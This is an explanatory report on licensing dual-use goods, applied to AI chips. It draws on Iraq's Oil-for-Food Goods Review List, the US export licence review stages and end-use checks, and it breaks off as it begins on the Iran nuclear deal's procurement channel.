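# Licensing dual-use goods and AI compute: control lists, staged approval and independent checks

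## What licensing a dual-use good involves

Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses, and include machine tools, chemicals, lasers and computers. Governments license their transfer because a ban would hurt the many buyers who want them for ordinary purposes, while unrestricted sale would help the few who do not. The exporter or buyer applies for a licence for a particular transfer, and officials review the item and its recipient. Licences often carry conditions. The United States now applies this method to the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems.

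Cement is an everyday example of a dual-use good because it can build houses or line tunnels. According to DW's *UN brokers Gaza reconstruction deal*, Israel worried after the war in Gaza in the summer of 2014 that Hamas would use concrete to rebuild its tunnels rather than people's homes. That November, the United Nations estimated that some 60,000 shelters needed repair with cement or other dual-use materials before winter. The same cement could serve either purpose, so inspecting it would not show whether it was going into a home or a tunnel.

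AI chips are dual-use goods because they do a great deal of arithmetic very quickly, and the arithmetic looks much the same whether the resulting system reads X-rays or picks targets. The United States restricts sales of advanced semiconductors to China because they could help China build military systems that use AI, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

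### The terms

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports. *Part 772*, the glossary in its regulations, defines dual-use items as "Items that have both commercial and military or proliferation applications", where proliferation means the spread of weapons of mass destruction and missiles. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's regulation, has nearly the same wording but expressly includes software and technology, so an emailed blueprint can need a licence just as machinery can.

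A control list identifies the items that need a licence, usually by technical parameters such as speed, purity or precision. The American and European lists each have ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace and propulsion. For AI chips, the main American parameter is total processing performance, a measure of computing speed weighted by the length of the numbers the chip processes. The Bureau of Industry and Security has the applicant calculate this figure for each chip in a product and add up the results.

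Whether an export needs a licence depends on more than whether the item is on a control list. In the EU, an unlisted item also needs authorisation if its buyer intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that relatively few dual-use exports need a licence, because the requirement depends on the destination, use and user as well as the item.

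A licence is official permission for a stated transfer of a stated item to a stated user. The end user is whoever finally uses the item, and the American definition excludes forwarding agents and intermediaries. The end use is what the end user does with the item. Diversion means passing a licensed item to a user or a use that the licence does not allow. It can happen without the item being shipped elsewhere, as when a contractor uses cement licensed for a building to line a tunnel under the approved site.

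A third-party verifier is a body that checks the facts on which a licence depends and is neither the licensing authority nor a party to the transaction. The UN took this role in Gaza. An American official who visits a foreign factory to check what happened to a licensed machine is not a third-party verifier, even if the check is honest, because the official works for the government that issued the licence.

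### Four regimes and their common sequence

Most of the evidence on how licensing works comes from four cases.

- From 1996 to 2003 the UN's Oil-for-Food programme let Iraq, under sanctions since its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, sell oil and buy civilian goods, and in its last phase contracts for goods outside a published Goods Review List could skip the Security Council's sanctions committee, as UN News' *Security Council adjusts reviewable list of goods under Iraq oil-for-food programme* described in December 2002.
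- The Gaza Reconstruction Mechanism, which the UN brokered in September 2014, let building materials into Gaza under UN monitoring.
- The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran created a procurement channel through which other states could ask the Security Council to approve sales to Iran of goods with nuclear uses.
- The United States licenses dual-use exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS processed 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, against 24,782 ten years earlier, in figures that GAO published.

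These regimes had very different politics. The steps were much the same.

| Step | Information it needs | Who holds that information |
|---|---|---|
| An authority lists the item | Which technical features make it dangerous, and who else makes it | Manufacturers, military and intelligence agencies |
| A user, or a supplier on the user's behalf, applies | Specification, quantity, destination, all the parties, intended use | The applicant and, for the intended use, the end user |
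| Reviewers decide, in stages | Whether the parties are genuine, and what they have done before | Licensing officials, other ministries, intelligence agencies |
| The goods move | What left, by which route, and who took delivery | Exporter, carrier, customs |
| Someone checks their use | Where the item is and what it is doing | The end user, until an inspector arrives |
| The authority punishes breaches | Proof of who did what, and what they knew | Inspectors, investigators and the parties themselves |

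A license application consists mostly of statements by people who want it approved. The end user knows best what will happen to the goods, but a dishonest end user also has the strongest reason to lie about it.

Regulators try to ensure that the statements in licence applications are complete and to deter false ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, the chapter of the American rules on applications, requires the applicant to disclose the names and addresses of all parties to the transaction, and treats a licence obtained without that disclosure as void. European exporters must tell the authorities the end user, the country of destination and the end use, and must keep detailed records for five years. But in an ordinary American export the applicant is the exporter, a person in the United States, who may know the end use only from the customer's description.

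Officials hold other information about an application, but they do not always share it with each other. In the American system, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State each make their own recommendation on an application. BIS writes reports on how risky a foreign party is, but keeps them on a classified website that few staff in the other departments can open. Energy officials told GAO that they do not always know such a report exists. The public sees even less, because information about licence applications stays confidential unless the Commerce Secretary or the Under Secretary in charge of BIS approves its release.

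Punishment is the last step in the sequence, and it comes late. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers BIS's enforcement of its controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS had opened 290 cases and closed seven, and a case generally takes four to five years to close. A licensing authority therefore has to decide on new shipments before it knows whether earlier ones led to convictions.

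### Two ways to be wrong

A licensing authority can err by refusing a harmless transfer or by approving a harmful one. Delaying a harmless transfer is the same kind of error as refusing it. If a family needs cement to repair its roof by January, cement that arrives in March is too late, even though the transfer was approved.

Suppose the reviewer of a licence application puts the probability of diversion at *p*, the benefit of a harmless transfer at *B* and the damage from a diverted one at *H*. Approval is then worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH* on average and refusal is worth nothing, so the reviewer should approve when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the damage would be nine times the benefit, the cut-off is one in ten. A government that comes to fear diversion more will raise *H*, which lowers the cut-off and leads reviewers to refuse more applications. Some of the additional refusals will prevent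 diversion, but others will block harmless transfers that the old cut-off would have allowed, because changing the cut-off doesn't improve anyone's estimate of *p*.

Suppose ten of a hundred applicants for cement intend to divert it. Reviewers who have only the paperwork and refuse any application with a doubtful feature might stop nine of the ten but also turn away fifty honest builders. If they refuse only the plainly suspicious applications, they might turn away ten honest builders but stop only five diverters. As long as they have only the paperwork, they can't stop more diverters without turning away more honest builders, or approve more honest builders without letting more diverters through.

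Now suppose an inspector visits every site, exposing nine diverters and wrongly condemning five builders. Inspection then catches as many diverters as the strict rule, with a tenth as many wrongful refusals. The gain comes entirely from what the inspector learned. The basic case for verification is that it adds information, whereas making a policy stricter or looser only trades one kind of mistake for the other.

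Officials in the US departments that review license applications told GAO that they have at times recommended denying an application to get more information from BIS, which shares more of what it knows once a formal dispute begins. Some of those applications may well have been harmless, but they still took longer.

The main American tool for learning more is the end-use check, an on-site visit to a party to the transaction, either before the licence decision or after shipment. The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls* describes the check as a way to find out whether the party is a reliable recipient. A visit before the decision changes the estimate for that transfer, while a later one comes too late for cement that is already in a tunnel wall but changes the estimate for the buyer's next application. Expecting a visit also gives a buyer a reason not to misuse the goods.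 If BIS cannot complete a check, it may examine the company's later applications more closely or add the company to one of its public lists of suspect parties.

BIS carried out only 1,509 checks in 2023, about one for every 25 licence applications it processed, and some of those were on exports that had not needed a licence. Checks also take time. If every shipment has to wait two months for an inspection, fewer legitimate buyers are refused but all of them are delayed, and for a builder in winter that delay may be as bad as a refusal.

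### Testing, locating and observing

People use the word verification for three different jobs, and success at one of them says little about the others.

Testing an item reveals false descriptions and settles whether the control list applies. For example, a laboratory can confirm the grade of a cement, and an engineer can confirm that a chip is the model on the invoice and runs at the declared speed.

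A storekeeper can confirm where goods are by counting bags in a warehouse, and an inspector can do the same for servers by reading their serial numbers in the data centre. These checks detect theft, resale and transshipment. Transshipment means routing goods through an intermediary country, and is a common way around an embargo.

Observing use establishes what the item does, which is usually what the licensing authority cares about. An inspector can do this for cement by going to the building and looking at the wall, but it is much harder for a chip. The chip can sit in the right rack with the right serial number while it trains a model that the licence forbids, and the person giving it instructions may be working over a network from another country. An inspector who reads the serial number can't tell from it what the chip is training or who is controlling it.

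The American end-use check combines these jobs in one visit and one rating. Officers confirm that the goods are accounted for and that the recipient is using them as intended, then recommend a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023 they made 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 544 of these as favourable, 38 as unfavourable and 94, about one in seven, as unverified. Unverified means that the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the company refused access or could not be found, or because nobody could establish what had happened to the item.

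BIS staff choose the shipments they think are risky, not a random sample, so the 38 unfavourable ratings don't give a rate of diversion. The auditors also found that staff chose inconsistently, with one specialist searching transactions from the past year and another going back five years. Unfavourable ratings rose from 2 of 174 checks in the first year to 36 of 502 in the second, which could reflect more diversion, better targeting or both. The 544 favourable ratings also have limits. A favourable rating for a lathe can be based on seeing the parts it makes, but an inspector can't see what a rack of servers is computing by looking at it.

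### Why compute

Compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models, attracts proposals of this kind because it resembles a controllable good more than AI's other inputs do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out why. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold. Large-scale AI often needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, which makes it expensive and hard to hide. Very few firms can design and manufacture the chips, so an authority has only a few suppliers to supervise, and it can measure computing power, unlike the quality of an idea. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledged weak points: small specialised models that are dangerous without much computing, progress in algorithms and hardware, and the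 incentive that any control gives people to evade it. Measuring how much computing a chip can do also doesn't show what anyone uses it for.

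## Control lists: from open-ended objections to published criteria

Almost anything can help an army, so a licensing authority can't forbid everything that could. Its control list has to describe the controlled goods precisely enough for a supplier to tell whether a product needs a licence. The UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq is an unusually good case for judging what a list contributes, because the Security Council ran it for years without a binding list and then adopted one.

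### What an entry looks like

In November 2001 the Security Council published a draft list of goods that Iraq could import only with special permission. One entry, under heavy military transport, covered low-bed trailers that could carry more than 30 tonnes and were at least 3 metres wide, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme for Six Months* (2001). Such trailers can carry bulldozers or tanks. The entry relied on two measurements that anyone can read off a specification sheet, not on the buyer's intentions. The supplier and the official could therefore check the same facts, and a supplier who thought the official had made a mistake could cite them.

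A trailer rated at 29 tonnes fell outside this entry, though it is nearly as useful to an army as one rated at 31. Every threshold excludes some items that are nearly as useful as those it covers, and how much this matters depends on whether a buyer can make up the difference with more units. The trailer threshold works for a 50-tonne tank, because two 29-tonne trailers can't carry one. But a determined buyer can get around a threshold on pump size with little more than extra money and floor space, since two small pumps side by side move as much liquid as one large pump.

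In December 2002, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1454 (2002)* revised the criteria for reviewing trailers. The new entry started at 20 tonnes and 2 metres, which brought in smaller trailers. But a trailer now needed review only if it also had a bed no higher than 1.2 metres, at least three axles and large tyres.

Some entries cannot be reduced to a number. The draft list covered components "specially designed" for airborne radar, which depends partly on what the engineer intended, so honest experts can disagree. The drafters also wrote exceptions into some entries. Encryption products, for example, needed no review if shops sold them to anyone and buyers could install them without much help but could not easily change the encryption.

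### Holds without a list

Under the older procedure, a supplier's government sent each contract to the Office of the Iraq Programme, the UN office that ran Oil-for-Food. The office could itself pass contracts made up entirely of pre-approved goods, mainly food and medicine. It sent the rest to the Council's sanctions committee, known as the 661 Committee after the resolution that created it in 1990. All fifteen Council members sat on the committee, and any one of them could place a contract on hold. A member who objected to a single item had to hold the whole contract, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). Holds had no time limit, so one member could delay a contract indefinitely, according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002).

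The backlog grew along with the programme. The Council raised the limit on Iraq's oil exports in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), and removed it a year later. Iraq could then buy more, and the programme expanded from food and medicine into repairing infrastructure, which requires many parts that also have military uses. The United Nations reported that in July 2001 the committee had 1,450 contracts worth $3.5 billion on hold, and that in one week it released 15 and put another 33 on hold.

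By late June 2002 the number had reached 2,202, worth over $5.4 billion, according to the committee's annual report, published as the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 6 March 2003 from the Chairman* (2003). That was probably close to the peak, because the UN then began to clear the backlog. For comparison, by the end of October 2002 Iraq had received goods worth just under $25 billion since the programme began, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraphs 7 and 8* (2002).

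The United States placed about nine in ten of the holds. Some 60 American officials examined proposed sales for possible military uses and checked what each end user had done with similar goods before. GAO gave examples of contracts on hold in spring 2002. One was for oil-well equipment that included detonators and explosive charges. Another was for tyre-making equipment and insecticides, and included proscribed dual-use chemicals. A third, for water trucks, was on hold pending technical specifications.

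GAO considered the American review the most thorough on the committee and thought it applied the UN's resolutions firmly. Critics thought it went much too far. MERIP, a research organisation on the Middle East, argued that the United States blocked supplies for farming, water treatment and electricity even when the UN's weapons inspectors had found no security threat in them. In *Invisible War*, a book on the sanctions, Gordon criticised American definitions of "dual use" that could count water pipes, laundry detergent and child vaccines as ingredients of weapons.

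These accounts may well describe the same behaviour. An official would have had to answer for letting a weapon component through, but nobody had to answer for a late water pump. The rules did not specify how much doubt justified a hold, so a cautious official had good reason to impose one and keep it in place.

### The Goods Review List

Before resolution 1409, Iraq needed specific permission to import anything except the pre-approved goods. The resolution, which the Council adopted unanimously on 14 May 2002, allowed Iraq to import any civilian product that was not on a new Goods Review List. Only the listed goods would still go to the 661 Committee.

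The 332-page list combined goods with uses in nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes with dual-use goods from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states on conventional arms and related technology. Another part covered items such as computers, lasers and telecommunications, and the United States and Russia had argued over it until April. Weapons were not on the list because the Council banned them outright. Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Mohammed al-Douri, said the list would still prevent any development of the Iraqi economy.

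Under the procedure the Council attached to the list, experts from UNMOVIC, the UN's weapons inspectorate for Iraq, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now checked each contract against the list. The time limits below come from the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq, Extends ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme* (2002).

| Step | Time allowed | What happens when the time runs out |
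|---|---|---|
| The Office of the Iraq Programme checks that the application is complete and registers it | 10 working days | The procedure sets no consequence |
| UNMOVIC and IAEA experts compare the goods with the list | 10 working days | The application counts as approved |
| The supplier responds to a notice that an item is on the list | 10 working days | The item goes to the 661 Committee |
| The 661 Committee decides on the listed item | 10 working days, or 20 after receiving further information | The item counts as approved |
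| The supplier answers a request for more information, at any stage | 90 days | The application becomes inactive, and lapses after another 90 days |
| The supplier asks the committee to reconsider a refusal | 30 working days | The refusal stands |

An application with no listed goods and no missing information could therefore get through in 20 working days. One with a listed item could take 40 if the supplier used its full ten days to respond and nobody asked for anything more.

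Under the old system, delay had always counted against the supplier, whoever caused it. Now the supply went ahead if the experts or the committee did nothing. If the supplier did nothing, the application became "inactive" after 90 days, meaning officials stopped work on it, and after 180 days it lapsed and the supplier had to apply again.

Under the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Reconsideration Procedures*, a supplier whose contract contained a listed item could send new technical information and ask the experts to look again, or it could remove or replace the item. It could also let the item go straight to the committee, or first ask the UN to assess how refusal would affect Iraqi civilians and how likely the item was to be diverted. This assessment could take up to 30 days, according to the office's glossary.

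The supplier could now ask for immediate approval of the unlisted goods in a contract, so those goods no longer had to wait. No supplier did so in the first four months, perhaps because part of a contract was often not worth shipping without the rest, such as pipes for a water plant without the pumps.

### A contract for water trucks

One of GAO's examples is a $34 million contract for water trucks. The supplier negotiated it with Iraq, and the supplier's government sent it to the 661 Committee in New York. The contract was then held up pending more specifications on the trucks' composition and load capacity. The request was reasonable, because a chassis that carries a heavy water tank can carry other heavy loads. But no rule specified what weight would be too much or required the committee to decide once it had the answer.

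Under the new procedure, the Office of the Iraq Programme first sorted all the contracts already on hold. It sent back those with items from an earlier UN list of weapons-related goods, and their suppliers could apply again. It passed the rest to the experts. Contracts for water trucks would normally have gone to the experts.

The experts might well have asked for the same specifications, but the supplier would now have 90 days to answer, and the experts would have ten working days to compare the answer with the list. If no entry covered the trucks, the office would approve them, and the supplier would get its money from Iraq's oil account once private inspection agents at the border confirmed the delivery. If an entry covered them, the contract would go back to the same committee, where a member could still refuse it.

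That second outcome was a real possibility, because most of the listed items the experts found were heavy vehicles. From 31 December 2002, under resolution 1454, a truck needed review if it had any of several features, including all-wheel drive, a reinforced chassis, a payload of 20 tons or an engine of at least 370 horsepower. A water truck for bad roads could easily have one of these. But the supplier could now read the entry and offer a smaller truck with two-wheel drive. Under the old procedure, it would have had to guess which change, if any, would satisfy the member who had placed the hold.

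### What the list changed

By the end of 2002 the experts had reassessed 1,860 of the old holds. They found no listed item in 969 of them, worth over $1.6 billion, and the Office of the Iraq Programme approved these. The goods included medicines, laboratory supplies, water-treatment equipment, generators and pumps. The experts found listed items in 119 other holds and still had questions about another 753.

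About half of the contracts the experts reviewed contained nothing that counted as a concern under the Council's published criteria. That supports the critics, though it doesn't prove that all 969 holds were mistakes. The list was a compromise between governments, and an official could have had good reason to worry about something the negotiators had left off.

The committee also had much less to review. Only 193 applications contained listed items, or 4.2 per cent of those the experts had reviewed under the new procedure, including the old holds. The committee was strict with these, rejecting 53 of the 74 it had finished with by the end of the year. The list had removed most goods from the committee's review, but it provided no criterion for approving or rejecting the rest.

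In October 2002 the committee added a second list, this time of goods that the Office of the Iraq Programme could approve by itself. The office had proposed 5,991 everyday items, and the committee accepted all but 103. The final list, of just under 6,000 items, covered food for the monthly ration, basic medicines, school supplies, clothing, seeds, fertilisers and basic construction materials, according to UN News' *Iraq*. Contracts made up only of these goods needed no review by the experts or the committee. By the end of December the office had approved 198 of them, worth $327 million. Such a list saves expert time for harder cases, but what belongs on it depends on what a government fears in a particular place. Israel worried about cement in Gaza, for example, while in Iraq the committee let basic building materials through without expert review.

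### How much of the change was real

The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 March 2003 from the Chairman* (2003), the committee's report on that phase of the programme, lists no applications as formally on hold at 31 October 2002. But it lists 739 applications for humanitarian goods, worth $2.8 billion, as "non-compliant" or inactive. The UN used "non-compliant" to mean that the experts needed more information, which was also why the water trucks had been on hold. At the end of the year the experts still had questions about old holds worth almost $2.6 billion, nearly half the value of the original backlog.

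Some of the improvement was therefore a change of label, but these suppliers also now had a specific question from technical experts and a promise of a decision within ten working days of answering it. A supplier that couldn't answer was no better off than before, and its application would eventually lapse.

Suppliers could also ask the 661 Committee for permission to sell Iraq goods paid for from outside the Oil-for-Food account. These requests allow a rough comparison, because the Goods Review List procedure didn't apply to them and UNMOVIC and the IAEA didn't review them. In 2002 the committee processed 8,898 of them, approving 3,847, placing 831 on hold and blocking 4,218. The UN Secretary-General thought the absence of expert review had led to "a considerable amount of unnecessary holds or blocks". His staff couldn't tell applicants whether a block was related to the list.

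In the same year, the same committee blocked almost half of the requests it judged without the list. That is fairly good evidence that the new procedure made a difference, but the two groups of requests weren't alike. Those outside the programme were worth about $41 billion in total, nearly four times Iraq's oil revenue under the programme that year, so many were probably speculative. The UN also didn't control the money behind them, which gave members another reason for suspicion.

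Faster approval didn't always mean that goods arrived. Iraq's oil exports had fallen from over two million barrels a day in 2000 to under one million in some months of 2002, partly because Iraq suspended them at times and partly because of a pricing dispute. By the end of October 2002, the programme had no money to pay for 1,552 approved contracts worth $2.98 billion. Deliveries are therefore a poor measure of how well the list worked, because they also depended on funding, and approval counts don't show the shortage of money.

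It's harder still to say whether the list kept military goods out, because a control list can only cover goods that somebody declares. GAO estimated that Iraq earned $6.6 billion from smuggled oil and illegal charges between 1997 and 2001, and Iraq could spend that money on goods that never went through the UN. Resolution 1409 did nothing about this trade.

The new system was also short-lived, and the list never operated under stable conditions for a full year. The UN started registering contracts under it in July 2002, and the Secretary-General's favourable assessment that November covered only four months. The Council rewrote parts of the list in December, and the invasion of Iraq began the following March. By July 2003 UN and Iraqi experts were meeting advisers from the occupation authority to choose which contracts to deliver first, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Weekly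 Update* (2003).

### Quantity as a trigger

The December changes came about because of a weakness in the original list, which left out atropine. Atropine is an ordinary medicine that also works as an antidote to nerve gas, so an army planning to use nerve gas would want it for its own soldiers. Kerr reports in *Oil-for-Food Extended, Goods Review List Revised* that the United States believed Iraq was importing goods like atropine for military purposes. The White House said that Iraq's efforts to get atropine raised concerns about chemical weapons.

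In resolution 1454, adopted on 30 December 2002, the Security Council made the review of certain goods, such as atropine, depend on the quantity ordered. Listing all atropine would have sent every hospital order to the committee, while leaving it off the list would have let Iraq buy as much as it liked. The Council told the Secretary-General to work out within 60 days how much of these goods Iraqi civilians normally used. The UN Secretariat would approve purchases up to that rate and refer anything above it to the committee.

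Suppose Iraqi hospitals ordinarily used 100,000 ampoules of a drug in a year. An order for 20,000 would go through, but an order for a million ampoules of the same drug would go to the committee. This method only works if somebody adds up the orders, because otherwise a buyer can split a million ampoules among fifty suppliers. The UN could add up Iraq's orders because every contract paid for from the oil account passed through one office.

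The Council applied these rates to concentrated atropine, to the autoinjectors that soldiers use to give themselves antidotes, and to some pesticides, antibiotics and materials for growing bacteria. It allowed for ordinary needs, for example by exempting phosphides from review when they came with a grain shipment at no more than 20 grams per tonne. Phosphides protect stored grain from pests but can also serve as a source of toxic gas. The Council also added goods for reasons unrelated to quantity, such as certain corrosion-resistant pumps and valves, fast boats and flight simulators for civilian aircraft.

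Thirteen members voted for the resolution, while Russia and Syria abstained. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, said the changes affected purely civilian goods as well as dual-use ones, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme* (2002). He objected especially to the restrictions on vehicles, and said the committee was already blocking virtually all requests for trucks, which made it harder to distribute humanitarian goods. An American official told Kerr that Russia sold heavy trucks to Iraq. Russia did have a commercial interest, but Lavrov's complaint also fits the committee's figures for that year, when heavy vehicles made up most of the listed items and most of the committee's decisions were refusals.

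Syria objected that Iraq was now cooperating with weapons inspectors, so the Council should lift sanctions rather than add to them. Its ambassador also said he had not had enough time to study such a technical list.

The consumption rates were due at the end of February 2003, about three weeks before the invasion. The idea is sensible, but Iraq provides almost no evidence of how well it works.

### Whether to publish the line

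The main benefit of publishing a control list is that suppliers can predict how reviewers will decide. They can check a product before signing a contract, change it if it falls on the wrong side of a threshold, and challenge an official who has misread the specifications. Publication also restrains the reviewers. In Iraq, experts had to explain in writing when they found a listed item, whereas under the old system a member could object out of general unease.

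A published list also helps dishonest buyers. It shows them which goods worry the authority, and they can order goods just below a threshold or goods that nobody thought to include. Makers of AI chips later redesigned products to fit under American thresholds, and they had no need to hide this. Atropine is the nearest example from Iraq, but it is a weaker one, because the American government described only a suspicion about Iraq's purpose and hospitals had a real use for the drug.

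Keeping the criteria secret would make this kind of evasion harder, but a buyer who applies often enough can work out roughly where the line is from the refusals. Every honest supplier also has to guess. The old system in Iraq came close to secret criteria, since suppliers could not know what would satisfy a member, and by June 2002 it had left contracts worth more than $5.4 billion on hold. The drawback of a published list looks acceptable by comparison, provided that the authority can do something about goods the list misses.

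The European Union can control exports of unlisted goods that a buyer wants for weapons. The UN Security Council did not give its experts this power in Iraq. If a contract contained no listed or military item, the office approved it, even if the experts found the order strange. Under resolution 1454, the experts began recording ambiguous specifications and suspiciously large orders, but the record was for the next revision of the list and did not stop the contract under review.

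That made the speed of revision important, and the Council revised its list quickly only because the United States tied its support for renewing the programme to a review. The Council agreed on 4 December to consider changes within 30 days and adopted them on 30 December. France and China voted in favour, but France questioned how the negotiation had begun, and China thought more time would have produced a better list. Slow revision gives buyers longer to use gaps in a list, but revising it in under four weeks makes it more likely to cover goods that civilians need, such as ordinary trucks.

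## Staged approval: who reviews an application and by when

A control list specifies which goods need a licence, but governments must still decide whether to approve each application. The American procedure for dual-use exports and the procurement channel of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal both divided that decision into stages and set a time limit for nearly every one. They differed in who could stop an application. In the United States, departments of one government review it and a higher level can overrule any of them, whereas in the Iran channel any one of seven governments, including Iran's, could block a sale.

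### The American steps

*Part 750*, BIS's rules on processing applications, allows 90 calendar days for a decision or a referral to the President. The 90 days start when BIS registers the application, meaning that staff enter it into the electronic licensing system. If an application has gaps that BIS can't resolve, BIS returns it to the applicant. BIS treats a resubmitted application as new, so the 90 days start again.

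BIS staff have the first nine days to check that the applicant has classified the item correctly, ask for any missing documents, and act on the application. They can approve it, announce that they intend to deny it, return it because the export needs no licence, or refer it to the other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application, though each can tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain types. Defense concentrates on national security and regional stability, and Energy on nuclear goods. State has a longer list of concerns that includes missiles, terrorism and sanctions.

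The departments have 30 days from the referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If a department finds information is missing, it has ten days to tell BIS. Groups of specialists from several departments can advise on missiles, nuclear goods, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing spacecraft. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and the regulation behind them. If it doesn't do so within the 30 days, the rules treat it as having no objection to whatever BIS decides.

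When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, considers the departments' recommendations and anything the applicant says in person at an open session. The chair decides without a vote and can side with one department against the others. A department that disagrees has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, can file the appeal, so a career official who wants to appeal must first persuade a political appointee.

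The Export Administration Review Board is above that committee, and its voting members are the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. Only the head of a department can appeal to the board, or appeal the board's decision to the President.

*Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, says an amendment in the House debate on the defence bill for fiscal year 2022 would have let any one agency's view dominate the process. Under the rules as of March 2026, the Operating Committee's chair still decided.

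### One disputed application

Suppose an American firm applies to sell a machine tool to a car-parts factory abroad, and BIS registers the application on Monday 2 March 2026. Defense wants a denial, the other departments favour approval, and Defense appeals at every level. The dates below are the latest possible if each stage takes all the time the rules allow and nothing suspends the deadlines.

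| Day | Latest date | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 March | BIS registers the application |
| 9 | 11 March | BIS refers it to Defense, Energy and State |
| 39 | 10 April | The departments make their recommendations |
| 53 | 24 April | The chair of the Operating Committee decides to approve |
| 58 | 29 April | Defense appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy |
| 69 | 10 May | The Advisory Committee votes to approve |
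| 74 | 15 May | The Secretary of Defense appeals to the Export Administration Review Board |
| 85 | 26 May | The board votes to approve |
| 90 | 31 May | The Secretary of Defense appeals to the President |

The stages use up the full 90 days. The procedure sets no deadline for the President, so an application that gets that far could wait much longer.

It could also take much longer, because several kinds of delay don't count towards the government's 90-day limit. Suppose Defense asks for the machine's specifications on 16 March and the applicant takes 14 days to supply them. BIS then has an officer visit the factory before the licence decision, and the visit takes another 45 days. These 59 days don't count, so the last date in the table moves from 31 May to 29 July. The government would still be within its limit, although the applicant would have waited 149 days.

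The visit stops the clock only if officials request it within five days of deciding that they need it and report the analysis within five days of finishing. The rules set no time limit for the visit itself. If the factory or its government prevents the visit, BIS considers that in its decision.

The clock can also stop while the applicant considers conditions BIS has proposed, while the State Department seeks a foreign government's assurance about the end use, or while the United States consults other governments under an international agreement. Certain exports to the military, police or intelligence services of Iran, North Korea or Syria also require 30 days' notice to Congress. The 90-day limit therefore restricts how long officials can deliberate, but an exporter can't use it to promise a delivery date.

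The effect of a missed deadline depends on who misses it. A department that stays silent for 30 days loses its say at that stage. If BIS or a committee chair is late, the applicant keeps waiting, because the application is not approved automatically. The regulation gives the chair of the Operating Committee 14 days to decide, but BIS's web page *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the decision as coming within 14 days "on average", so some decisions may take longer.

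A refusal has further stages. Suppose the chair had decided on 24 April to deny the machine tool and no department had appealed by 29 April. BIS would have had until 4 May to send the firm a notice of its intent to deny. The notice must cite the legal basis, describe any changes that would make BIS reconsider, and name an official the firm can discuss the case with. It must also explain the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as national security and foreign policy permit. The firm would have had 20 days to respond. Unless BIS then told the firm that the decision had changed, the denial would have become final on 18 June, and the firm could have appealed until early August.

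### What the reviewers could see

A 30-day limit is reasonable only if reviewers can find what they need within 30 days. GAO reported in June 2025 that the relevant information was spread over several computer systems. BIS processes applications in its own unclassified system, and the other departments review them in Defense's classified system. BIS's reports on risky foreign parties are on a separate classified website, which the other departments' staff need BIS's approval to use.

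BIS also circulates information by classified email, but it does this to prepare for meetings about applications the departments already disagree on. This explains why a department would recommend denial in order to learn more.

BIS acknowledged that no single system held everything the reviewers said they needed. It suggested changing its own system so that documents could pass into the shared one, and its 2025 budget request included $3.5 million to begin modernising its technology. But it considered Defense responsible for improving the shared system. Defense officials said that their system was meant to be the official database for every agency and that BIS used it only for referrals.

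GAO also reported that Defense officials had identified seven licences from which, they said, BIS had removed conditions that the departments had agreed on in the Operating Committee. Nobody had told the officials, who found out while looking up old licences as precedents for new applications.

BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven. It said the conditions on three of these repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and those on the other two covered items or uses that weren't part of the transaction. It relied on a 2014 memorandum that introduced a standard opening statement for licences because conditions restating existing rules were confusing exporters. Defense officials replied that the memorandum was outdated and didn't allow BIS to remove conditions on its own.

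Defense picked these seven licences as examples, and BIS processes tens of thousands of applications each year, so the seven don't show how common the practice was. BIS may also have been right that some of the conditions were redundant. But a department may agree to a sale only because of a condition, such as a limit on sending technology to countries that make aerospace parts for China. If BIS later deletes that condition, it issues a licence on terms the department didn't agree to.

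In 2023 BIS agreed to stop removing such conditions and to send disagreements about them to the dispute process instead. GAO doubted that this was enough, because the seven licences had already been through that process when BIS removed the conditions. GAO recommended that BIS consult the other departments before changing a condition, agree on written guidance with them and give them access to all relevant information. The Commerce Department accepted these recommendations.

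### The Iran procurement channel

The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for the lifting of sanctions. Iran could still buy nuclear and dual-use goods abroad for its permitted nuclear activities and for ordinary industry. *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal, required the UN Security Council's approval for most of these sales. The requirement covered goods on two lists, one nuclear and one dual-use, drawn up by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states. It also covered anything else that the exporting state thought could contribute to activities the deal did not allow.

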